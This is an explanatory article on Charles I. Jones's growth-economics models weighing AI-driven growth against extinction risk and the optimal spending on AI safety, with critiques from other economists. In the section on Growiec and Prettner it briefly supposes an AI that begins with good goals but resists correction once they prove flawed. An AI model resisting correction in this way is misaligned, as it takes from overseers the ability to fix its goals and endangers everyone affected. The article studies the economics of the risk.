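# Charles I. Jones on trading economic growth against AI existential risk

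## Before 2023: growth theory, the value of life and the possibility of a singularity

Charles I. (Chad) Jones is an economist at Stanford's Graduate School of Business who studies long-run economic growth. Since 2023 he has used standard models from his field to ask how much existential risk, meaning the probability that AI kills everyone, would be worth accepting for the growth AI might bring. Those models come from earlier research, some from nearly thirty years of work on where new ideas originate and others from the economics of health spending.

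In Jones's account, living standards rise because people find new ideas, and ideas come from researchers. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so a single discovery can raise everybody's income. But ideas get harder to find. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, the annotated list on his website, gives an example from his work with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb: doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. US income per person has still grown steadily, by 2.03% a year between 1870 and 2007, according to *The Facts of Economic Growth*. Jones attributes much of the growth of recent decades to rising education and a rising share of people doing research. Neither can rise forever, and once they stop, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and so ultimately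 on population growth. In 2014 Jones and John Fernald raised the possibility that machines could do research, which would make growth less dependent on population.

### Automation and weak links

Charles Jones worked it out in detail with two other growth economists, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). The paper became a book chapter in 2019, and Charles Jones has since posted a corrected copy with his notes in the margins. They treat AI as the latest stage of more than 200 years of automation, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip, which lets them compare their model with history.

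They start from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira. It is a task model: output needs many tasks, people do some of them, and machines do the rest. Total output is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology, K is capital (the machines), L is labor and α reflects the share of tasks that machines do. If A grows at rate g, income per person grows at g/(1−α), because a richer economy buys more machines and so multiplies the original gain. With g at 1%, raising α from one third to two thirds raises growth from 1.5% to 3%. Two centuries of automation should therefore have pushed growth steadily upward, along with the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. For most of the twentieth century both were roughly stable in the United States.

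The repair comes from William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slow-moving services expand. Economists call this the cost disease. Growth then depends less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and yet hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues build this in by making the tasks complements:

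Y = A · (∫ Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

Here Xᵢ is the amount of task i, and the integral adds up all the tasks. When ρ is negative, scarce tasks are weak links that limit total output, however much of the other tasks is done. Suppose ρ is −1 and every task starts at one unit. If machines raise output without limit in half of the tasks and the rest stay at one unit, total output at most doubles. If they do so in nine tenths of the tasks, it rises at most tenfold.

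The constraint is weaker when displaced workers can move to the tasks that remain. If machines do a share β of the tasks, each remaining task gets L/(1−β) units of labor. If machines also take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, labor per remaining task grows exponentially even with a constant population. In the paper's simulation, the economy then settles into steady growth, and capital's share of income levels off at about one third. People still receive about two thirds of income even as their share of the tasks approaches zero, because everything the machines make has become cheap.

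That simulation shows only that almost complete automation can coexist with ordinary growth. Its pace of automation is an assumption, and the steady path requires that technology not improve in any other way. If the machines themselves also get better, growth or the capital share generally rises in the model.

### When machines produce ideas

To bring research into the model, the authors reduce goods production to Y = A·L, with A now standing for the stock of ideas, and apply the task model to discovery:

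dA/dt = A^φ · F(B·K, C·S)

The left side is the flow of new ideas. S is the number of researchers, K is capital, F is the weak-links formula, and B and C adjust for the share of research tasks that machines do. The exponent φ is positive if existing knowledge makes new ideas easier to find, and negative if new ideas get harder to find because the easy ones have already been discovered.

As long as some research tasks need people, those tasks limit growth and keep it from becoming explosive. As capital accumulates, F tends toward C·S, and ideas grow in the long run at (growth of C + growth of S)/(1−φ), provided φ is below 1. Continuing automation raises that rate even with a constant number of scientists, because each scientist concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. A one-off burst of automation raises the level of income but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged.

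Complete automation of research is another matter. The researchers drop out of the equation, which becomes

dA/dt = K · A^φ

More ideas mean more output, more output pays for more machines, and more machines find more ideas. The authors first show the effect with a shortcut, putting A in place of K to get dA/dt = A^(1+φ). Dividing both sides by A^(1+φ) and integrating from a starting stock A₀ gives

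A(t) = [1 / (A₀^(−φ) − φt)]^(1/φ)

If φ is positive, the denominator shrinks to zero at the date T = 1/(φ·A₀^φ), when the stock of ideas and output both become infinite. Infinite income in finite time is a singularity in the strict sense. Exponential growth never produces one because its rate is fixed, whereas here the growth rate is A^φ, which rises with every discovery.

If ideas initially grow 2% a year and φ is one half, the equation produces a singularity after 100 years. At year 50, the stock of ideas has quadrupled and growth is 4% a year, which is fast but hardly alarming. Growth reaches 20% in year 90 and 200% in year 99.

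The result also holds when the model includes capital again. With a constant population, no depreciation and convenient units, ideas grow at the rate K·A^(φ−1) and capital at the rate A/K. The product of the two rates is A^φ. Ideas must eventually grow faster than capital. If they grew equally fast, A/K would be constant and so would capital's growth rate, but the growth rate of ideas, (K/A)·A^φ, would keep rising, which is a contradiction. So the square of the ideas' growth rate eventually exceeds A^φ, and the rate itself exceeds A^(φ/2). As before, a growth rate that rises with a positive power of A produces a finite date.

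Automating all goods production while ideas keep arriving at a steady rate g has a milder result. Output becomes Y = A·K. If society invests a share s of output and machines wear out at a yearly rate d, output grows at g + s·A − d. Since A rises exponentially, the growth rate has no upper limit, but it is finite on any given date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion and reserve Type II for the true singularity. Writers who predict a date for "the singularity" often don't make clear which they mean.

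A singularity doesn't strictly require machines to do everything. Suppose tasks substitute for one another somewhat more easily, as in Zeira's formula. Let a and b be the automated shares of goods tasks and research tasks, and let σ be the exponent on ideas in goods production. Output becomes infinite in finite time if

σ·b > (1−a)·(1−φ)

With a, b and φ all at one half, any σ above one half is enough for a singularity. Philip Trammell found a false step in the published proof of this result and supplied a correct derivation, which Jones acknowledged in February 2023. In January 2026 Jones added a more elegant proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The result stands, though it depends on how easily tasks substitute for one another. If tasks are weak links, every task must be automated to produce a singularity.

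The authors raise several objections to their own examples. Some essential task may resist automation. New ideas may also run out. If φ is negative, growth slows as knowledge accumulates, and the evidence that innovation is getting harder fits a low φ. An AI might avoid one cause of that trend, the long study that human researchers need to reach the frontier of a field. But if a field has a limited number of good ideas, an AI that is better at finding them would still face that limit.

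Physical law is a harder barrier, because it limits even a superintelligence that can do every task. Carnot's theorem, for example, caps the efficiency of the heat engines in power plants. If an essential input improves slowly, even infinite productivity elsewhere won't produce a singularity. Aghion and colleagues point out that computing speed has risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. An AI that improved its own intelligence without limit would make output infinite only if it could also raise the productivity of physical work without limit.

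Their last objection concerns incentives. If machines do the first step of each innovation instantly but the second step needs human research, new products displace old ones so quickly that nobody profits from that research, and growth tapers off. This objection no longer applies if machines can do the second step too.

The singularity seems best read as a result about acceleration. Under complete automation and a positive φ, growth keeps speeding up until it reaches some limit that the equations leave out. The model can't determine how rich people would be by then.

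### Why life gains value as people get richer

Jones's other line of work began with health. During the twentieth century, US life expectancy rose from under 50 years to 77 and average income rose about sevenfold. The economist William Nordhaus asked friends and colleagues whether they would rather have the health care of 2000 with the income of 1900, or the reverse. He concluded that the two gains were worth about the same, as Jones recounts in the research summary *Life and Growth* (2013). Hall and Jones (2007) used similar reasoning to explain why Americans spend a growing share of income on medicine. A third car adds less to a person's wellbeing than the first did, but an extra year of life still gives them a full year to enjoy everything else.

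To put a monetary value on this, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Inferring the value of a life from the value of a small risk relies on expected utility theory. As the philosopher John Broome puts it in *How to value a person's life*, a 1-in-10,000 risk of losing one's life is just 1/10,000 as bad as losing it.

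The models also need a utility function, a formula for how much wellbeing a year of consumption c provides. Jones uses a standard one with a constant added:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

The parameter γ is the curvature of utility, which governs how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if γ is 1 and by three quarters if γ is 2. Jones includes the constant ū because he sets the utility of being dead at zero. With γ above 1, the other term is negative (it is −1/c when γ is 2), so without a positive ū nobody would prefer living. Utility is also bounded in this case, because the negative term approaches zero as consumption grows, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. Log utility has no upper bound, though it rises slowly.

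The value of a year of life follows from the same function. A year is worth u(c) in units of wellbeing. Dividing by u′(c), the wellbeing that one more dollar brings, turns this into dollars, and dividing by c expresses it in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

because u′(c)·c equals c^(1−γ). In the log case v(c) is simply ū + log c.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, ties v(c) to US data. He takes a value of a statistical life of $10 million for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth 6.25 times average annual consumption, which he rounds to 6. Setting today's consumption to 1 then fixes ū at 6, 7 or 6.5 for a γ of 1, 2 or 3, respectively. The formula's results for the future differ greatly across these values of γ.

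| Consumption per person | v(c), γ = 1 | v(c), γ = 2 | v(c), γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice today's | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |
| Ten times today's | 8.3 | 69 | 649.5 |

When γ is 2, utility today is 6 and cannot exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would add only a sixth to the wellbeing in a year of life.

Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, a paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2016, applied this to growth itself. It opens with what he calls a Russian roulette model. Each generation lives for one period and chooses whether to do research. With probability 1−π research raises consumption by a fraction g, and with probability π it kills them. Comparing the expected gain with the expected loss, they go ahead if, approximately,

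g > [π/(1−π)] · v(c)

For a 2% gain, the generation accepts a risk of death of up to about 1 in 300 if v(c) is 6, and up to about 1 in 650 if v(c) is 13. With γ at 1 or above, v(c) keeps rising as generations get richer, so at some level of consumption even a tiny risk is too much and research stops. With γ below 1 (and ū at zero), v(c) is constant, so a society that accepts the gamble once will always accept it.

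Research also saves lives, and in the paper's fuller model, scientists choose between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that lower mortality. As the world gets safer, there are fewer deaths left to prevent, but each life is worth more. The second effect is stronger if γ exceeds 1 plus the elasticity of mortality, the percentage by which mortality falls when spending on safety rises 1%. Scientists then move steadily toward life-saving work. Consumption keeps growing, but more slowly than it could, and long-run growth in total GDP is unaffected because safety also counts as output.

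Jones puts the elasticity at 0.3 or less, so a γ above about 1.3 is enough. Most estimates of γ are higher than that, but some studies of saving behavior imply a γ below 1. Two studies find that the value of life rises about twice as fast as income, which suggests a γ near 2, but a survey of many others finds that it rises more slowly than income. Health's share of US research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to around 25% in 2007, which fits his theory, though other causes could explain the rise and he doesn't offer it as a test.

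*Life and Growth* mentions existential risks only in passing. In an online talk at Princeton's Markus Academy in May 2023, Jones (2023) combined his work on growth with his work on the value of life. He argued that AI might lift growth above 2%, which electricity and semiconductors never did, and that it therefore differs from nuclear technology in combining a risk of extinction with enormous potential benefits. The growth models allow consumption to rise faster than it ever has. The value-of-life models imply that people value survival more as consumption rises, and that if utility is bounded, even a singularity has a limited payoff. The question is then how large a risk of extinction, if any, such growth would be worth.

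## 2023–2024: how much extinction risk faster growth is worth

Jones addressed this question with two models in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper he released in November 2023. *American Economic Review: Insights* published a revised version, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, in December 2024. Both models use a standard device in economics called a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses for everyone and wants to maximize total wellbeing.

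### How long to run AI

In the first model, AI raises consumption at a rate g for as long as it runs, but each year of running it carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. The planner chooses the number of years, T. Consumption rises from c₀ to c₀·e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. Expected welfare is

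EU = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀·e^(gT))

where N is the population and ρ is the yearly rate at which the planner discounts future wellbeing. Running AI slightly longer brings extra consumption worth g·u′(c)·c to each person, and it puts u(c) at risk with probability δ. The best stopping point is where the two are equal:

g·u′(c)·c = δ·u(c)

Dividing both sides by δ·u′(c)·c leaves g/δ on the left and u(c)/(u′(c)·c), which is v(c), on the right. The rule is therefore

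v(c*) = g/δ

Population (N) and the discount rate (ρ) don't affect the planner's choice because they multiply gains and losses equally. The planner runs AI until the value of a year of life, which is 6 years of consumption today, reaches g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate with AI and δ is the annual extinction risk.

Jones set g at 10%, five times the US average of the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He tried yearly values of 1% and 2% for δ, which he called "completely made up". The results for 1% are as follows.

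| Curvature of utility (γ) | Consumption multiplies by | Years of AI | Total existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With a yearly δ of 1%, g/δ is 10, so v has to rise from 6 to 10. Under log utility, v is 6 + log c, so log c must reach 4. Consumption must therefore rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which is roughly the gap between the United States and the poorest countries. At 10% growth, this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or about two thirds. When γ is 2, v is 7c − 1, and consumption has to rise only to 11/7 of today's level.

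If δ is 2% a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth 6 times annual consumption, so the planner never turns AI on, whatever the curvature of utility. The break-even δ is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. Most people would regard guesses of 1% and 2% as similar, but the first leads to 40 years of AI and the second to none.

The one-in-three result, which was the subject of a press dispute in 2026, is easier to understand in units of wellbeing. Log utility rises from 6 to 10 when consumption rises 55-fold, and a two-thirds chance of 10 is worth 6.7, more than the original 6. The planner chooses a one-in-three risk but would accept up to 40% for an all-or-nothing offer of the same gain.

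Under log utility, the formula also implies, oddly, that the planner takes more total risk when each year of AI is safer. At a yearly δ of 0.5%, AI runs for 140 years and the total risk is 50%. As δ approaches zero, the total approaches 63%. When γ is 2, the total is at most about 5.4% for any g and δ. So the one-in-three figure depends at least as much on log utility as on anything about AI.

Since v(c), the value of a year of life relative to consumption, rises with consumption, rich and poor people should disagree about AI. When γ is 2, someone with half the average US consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption, and would want to run AI even at a yearly extinction risk δ of 2%. People also differ in γ. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones said that the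 one-in-three result had surprised him, and that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

### A single gamble

Unlike the first model, the second includes growth without AI and benefits other than consumption. Here δ is the one-time probability that everyone dies immediately when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or a singularity makes consumption infinite at once. Mortality either stays at 1% or falls by half.

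The planner adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive at each date. Births add people at a rate b and deaths remove them at a rate m, so the effective discount rate is r = ρ − b + m. Jones sets ρ − b at 1%, which makes r 2% without AI. With γ above 1 and today's consumption set to 1, total welfare is

U(g, m) = N₀ · [ū/r − 1/((γ−1)·(r + (γ−1)·g))]

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone were already at the ceiling of wellbeing, ū. The second is the shortfall from that ceiling, which growth reduces. Adopting AI makes sense if (1−δ) times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it, so the risk cutoff is

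δ* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀)/U(g_AI, m_AI)

with the subscript 0 marking the economy without AI. The working paper has these cutoffs:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (near log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The γ = 2 row can be checked by hand. The ceiling is 7, so the first term is 7/0.02, or 350 per person. The shortfall is 1/0.04, or 25, without AI and about 8.3 with it. Welfare is therefore 325 without AI and about 341.7 with it, so the break-even extinction risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

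A singularity removes the shortfall altogether. If mortality stays the same, the cutoff simplifies to

δ* = [1/(1 + (γ−1)·v(c₀))] · [1/(1 + (γ−1)·g₀/r)]

or (1/7) × (1/2) = 7.1% when γ is 2. The first factor is the share of the maximum that people lack today: they have 6 out of a possible 7. The second reflects what ordinary growth would deliver anyway, which in discounted terms is half of the missing seventh. If γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones found that implication unappealing.

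Longer lives justify a much larger risk than faster growth does. Halving mortality lowers r from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the first term from 350 to about 467. The planner gets a third more life-years, after discounting, and these don't have diminishing returns as extra consumption does. The gamble then breaks even at a three-quarters chance of survival, so the cutoff is about 25% from longer lives alone. Faster growth raises it to 29%. In his May 2023 lecture, Jones described this as trading lives against lives instead of lives against consumption.

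Putting more weight on the future can raise or lower the cutoff. If AI brings a singularity but does not change mortality, ordinary growth would still bring people close to the ceiling on utility eventually. A patient planner therefore gains little from getting there early and risks losing everything that comes after. When Jones lowered ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, the cutoff at γ = 2 fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as r does.

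If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from about 30% to 91%. The effective discount rate, r, is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the first term becomes 11 times as large. The 91% cutoff depends heavily on r being almost zero with AI. If ρ − b were −0.5%, welfare with AI would be infinite. Jones anticipated the worry that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and offered a simpler case with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. In that case, doubling life expectancy doubles the number of people alive, and a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50%.

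The 2023 version's claim that concern for the far future could justify a 90% risk doesn't seem to have survived revision. Tom Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post that summarizes and extends Jones's work, describes a later form of the second model. It separates the rate at which individuals discount their own future from the rate at which society discounts future generations. If individuals use 1%, halving mortality raises the discounted length of a life from 50 years to about 67, and the cutoff is again about 25%, even when the planner gives future generations full weight. Jones (2025), in the conference slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, summarizes the published paper in the same way, with cutoffs of 33% with log utility, 2% or less at a γ of 2 or 3, and 25% if mortality halves, even with a social discount rate of zero.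 In both versions, bounded utility makes people cautious and longer lives make them bolder.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Much of the benefit from lower mortality comes from the planner's total utilitarianism, under which twice as many people means twice as much welfare. The pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, objected that an AI able to double lifespans would surely affect birth rates too. Letting AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year increased the acceptable risk from 30% to 52%, and still faster population growth would justify near-certain extinction. harsimony then tried giving extra people diminishing value. Using the logarithm of population gave an acceptable risk of 36%, and a more sharply curved function gave 8%. The 36% depends on harsimony's choice to set today's population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, which gives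 the people already alive no weight. With the actual number of people, a percentage point of population growth would hardly matter.

The planner also regards a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones argued that each individual faces a 10% chance of dying either way, but acknowledged that many people don't see the two as equally bad and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. In the working paper, the two are equivalent because births are proportional to the population, so a death from cancer also eliminates all of that person's potential descendants, much as extinction would. In reality, the survivors can have more children. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) found that reproduction can partly or fully offset the risk of individual death, but that nothing offsets extinction. If they are right, a planner who cares about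 the survival of humanity should give a cure for cancer less weight than it has in the second model.

The result also depends on how fast the economy would grow without AI. The first model assumes no growth, which overstates the benefit of AI. Houlden allowed for 2% growth after AI is turned off and spread the risk over time. With near-log utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly existential risk (δ), the optimal time to run AI fell from 37 years to 15, which cut the total risk from about 31% to 14%. The change made less difference when AI growth was much faster.

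The second model assumes that the economy would grow at 2% forever without AI. Jones's own theory suggests this growth may not last, because population growth is slowing and ideas are getting harder to find. If the economy stagnated without AI, the cutoff at γ = 2 with unchanged mortality would rise from 4.9% to about 12%. The model also assumes that mortality never improves without AI. If ordinary medicine halved mortality after 50 years, the 29% cutoff would fall to about 20%.

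The planner can't wait in either model. Jones conceded that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still lower the risk, and said that his calculations apply once it no longer can. His 2025 paper examined how much to spend on that work. In the second model, society loses little by waiting if AI brings only consumption. At γ = 2, with a one-time δ of 2%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers δ by more than about 0.16 percentage points. If AI would also halve mortality, more people die during the delay than if AI had arrived sooner, so the delay has to lower δ by about 0.6 points.

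Houlden examined pauses in the first model, with AI growth of 30% a year and a yearly δ of 1%. A six-month pause that cut the yearly δ by a tenth or a twentieth raised welfare only if curvature was low, and then only with a low discount rate or the larger cut. The biggest gain was 3.27%. It's hard to see why high curvature should count against a pause, since a planner with a γ of 2 loses little from six months without fast growth. In the set-up Houlden describes, with a 2% discount rate and ū at 7, a pause that lowers the yearly δ from 1% to 0.9% in fact raises welfare by about 0.2%.

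Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly δ falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, but no pause in many cases. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had mistakenly settled on local optima, which are better than nearby choices but not necessarily the best overall. With the corrected code, pauses are worthwhile in more cases, so the original table probably understates the case for waiting.

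In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026), Growiec and Prettner criticized Jones for treating extinction as a one-off risk at adoption. Extinction could also come later, if an AI began with good goals but resisted correction when they turned out to be flawed, or if the side effects of rapid growth built up until they were lethal. With AI growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, their planner would accept an AI that was certain to cause extinction, provided that this took at least 42 years under log utility or 196 years at γ = 1.5.

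For immediate extinction at the same rates, their cutoffs are 45% with log utility, 0.28% at γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% at γ = 2. (Their text gives the cutoff at γ = 1.5 as 0.0028%, but their table lists it as a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) They concluded that the planner should tolerate almost no risk unless utility is unbounded.

That is far stricter than Jones's result, and the difference comes almost entirely from how they value life. They set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and all three cutoffs are consistent with initial consumption of about 47,000 times that level. At γ = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with the 6 years Jones derived from what Americans pay for safety. With Jones's value of life and their growth and discount rates, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be about 8%.

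## 2025: how much to spend on reducing the risk

*The AI Dilemma* was about whether to adopt AI at all. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that companies will develop AI and asked how much people should spend to lower its existential risk. He circulated the paper in March 2025, and it became a chapter of the book *The Economics of Transformative AI*. He concluded that spending to lower the risk should in most cases be at least 1% of GDP a year.

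### From Covid-19 to a price for safety

Jones first thought the question too open-ended for standard economics, but then he found a benchmark in the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity to avoid it. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high as the risk from Covid-19. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

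Jones acknowledged that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In 2020 he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow had estimated that Americans would pay 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%. The economist Chevalier (2025) raised another weakness of the comparison in a published comment, *Existential AI risk*. People who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, whereas a country that pays for AI safety also protects everyone else.

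The value of a statistical life offers a firmer basis. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The amount is large because avoiding death preserves all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more. Spread over the 10 to 20 years before the risk arrives, $100,000 per person comes to roughly 5–10% of GDP a year. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and real spending would remove only part of it.

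### The spending model

In the model, AI carries a one-time risk of killing everyone T years from now. (In the 2023 model, T was the number of years of running AI.) Until then, people spend a share s of their income on mitigation and consume the rest. With income set to 1, expected welfare is

u(1−s) + (1−δ(s))·V

where δ(s) is the one-time probability of extinction given that spending, and V is the wellbeing people can expect in the rest of their lives if they survive. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Spending slightly more costs u′(c) in lost consumption and raises the chance of survival by −δ′(s), so at the optimum

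u′(c) = −δ′(s)·V

Multiplying both sides by s and dividing by u′(c)·c gives

s/(1−s) = η · δ · V/(u′(c)·c)

The first factor, η, is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk itself, and the third is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so a remaining life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. As a rough minimum, Jones assumed an η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. Since 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

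For a fuller answer, he needed a formula for how spending lowers the risk. It has two new parameters. The first, φ, is the share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove (it has nothing to do with the φ in the growth models). The second, ξ, is the fraction of that removable risk that one year's entire GDP would eliminate. In these terms,

δ(s) = (1−φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·(1−ξ)^(sT)

where δ₀ is the one-time risk without any spending and sT is the total spent, in years of GDP. In the baseline δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending one year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

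Jones set γ at 2. He also reduced the value of remaining life from 180 years of consumption to about 122, because a 40-year-old will be 50 when the risk arrives and because he discounted the future by 1% a year. The condition for the optimum becomes

4.23 · (1−s)² = 2^(10s)

where 4.23 is 10 × ln 2 × 0.5% × 122. Both sides are about 3 when s is 0.158. Jones's baseline answer is therefore 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. He then changed one assumption at a time.

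| Assumption | Optimal spending (% of GDP a year) | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| δ₀ = 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| δ₀ = 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| T = 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Modest concern for future people | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The last row adds one future generation, the same size as today's population, and values each newborn's life twice as highly as the remaining life of a 40-year-old. Optimal spending is lower when ξ is 0.8 than in the baseline because less money achieves the same reduction in risk.

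The curvature of utility, γ, matters far less here than it did for the decision to adopt AI. If the value of remaining life stays at 122 years of consumption, optimal spending is about 18% of GDP when γ is 1 and about 14% when γ is 3. In this model γ affects only how much it hurts to give up consumption now, not how much people would gain from becoming many times richer.

Sometimes the best amount to spend is nothing. When s is zero, the right side of the equation is 1, so if the left side is below 1, even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. The general condition for zero spending is

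T · ln(1/(1−ξ)) · φ · δ₀ · (value of remaining life) < 1

With everything else at the baseline, this happens if δ₀ is below about 0.24%, φ is below about 0.12 or ξ is below about 0.15. Optimal spending is about 2.7% of GDP when δ₀ is 0.3%, which is the mortality rate in the Covid-19 comparison and only just above the threshold.

Since the true values are unknown, Jones ran 10 million simulations with random ones. He drew δ₀ from 0 to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a statistical life from $5 million to $15 million and T from 5 to 20 years, with all values in each range equally likely. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% in 65.1%. When he let δ₀ go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%.

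### Counting the cost of all ten years

The baseline answer, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, fails a simple cost-benefit check. It costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point. If a person's remaining life is worth 122 years of consumption, that reduction is worth about 0.4 years of consumption. The model treats GDP and consumption as the same thing, so the cost is nearly four times the benefit.

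The cause appears to be that the formula for the risk includes ten years of spending, but the cost side includes only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of cost reduces the 4.23 in the equation to 0.42. The first dollar then brings a benefit worth 42 cents, so the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. The rough calculation has the same problem if people pay the 1.8% every year for ten years, because the result should then be 0.18%. Jones used the same equation and reported the same simulation results in his August 2025 slides. With the full cost included, most of those simulations would also give zero.

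With the other parameters at their baseline values and all ten years of cost counted, spending is worthwhile once the risk, δ₀, exceeds about 2.4%. If δ₀ were 5%, the lower of the two survey medians, optimal spending would be 8.3% of GDP a year.

The 1% recommendation can also be tested without a formula for the risk. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 per American. Jones valued the 30 years a typical person would then have left at $7.5 million, so the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.11 percentage points. Under his baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by only about 0.03 points. Whether to spend 1% of GDP therefore depends mostly on how much the money would reduce the risk.

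### What the money would achieve

Jones chose his values for φ and ξ without data. Measuring them directly is hardly possible, because nobody can observe how often extinction would have happened without a given research program. Other estimates also rest on judgment, but some are much more optimistic.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosophers Shulman and Thornley considered a US program against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They put its cost at under $400 billion over a decade and assumed it would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still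 well above the program's cost.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the case doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Shulman and Thornley see this as an advantage, because arguments from the enormous number of possible future people would justify sacrifices that voters would never accept. Jones's baseline is also selfish in that it doesn't depend on the value of future people's lives.

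Shulman and Thornley's assumption about effectiveness is far more generous than Jones's. In his baseline, $400 billion would lower the extinction risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. They defend their figure of 0.1 points only by saying that the program would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 ways the decade might go. They also allot no more than $10 billion of the total to AI safety and governance, so their argument supports a much smaller AI budget than his does.

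It's also unclear what the money should pay for. Gans replied to Jones in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI development dramatically, which Gans thinks won't happen because AI is too valuable. Lashkari wrote in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for lowering the risk would also affect how AI develops. If so, safety spending is hard to separate from the earlier question of how much AI to use, and part of the cost of that spending is lost growth.

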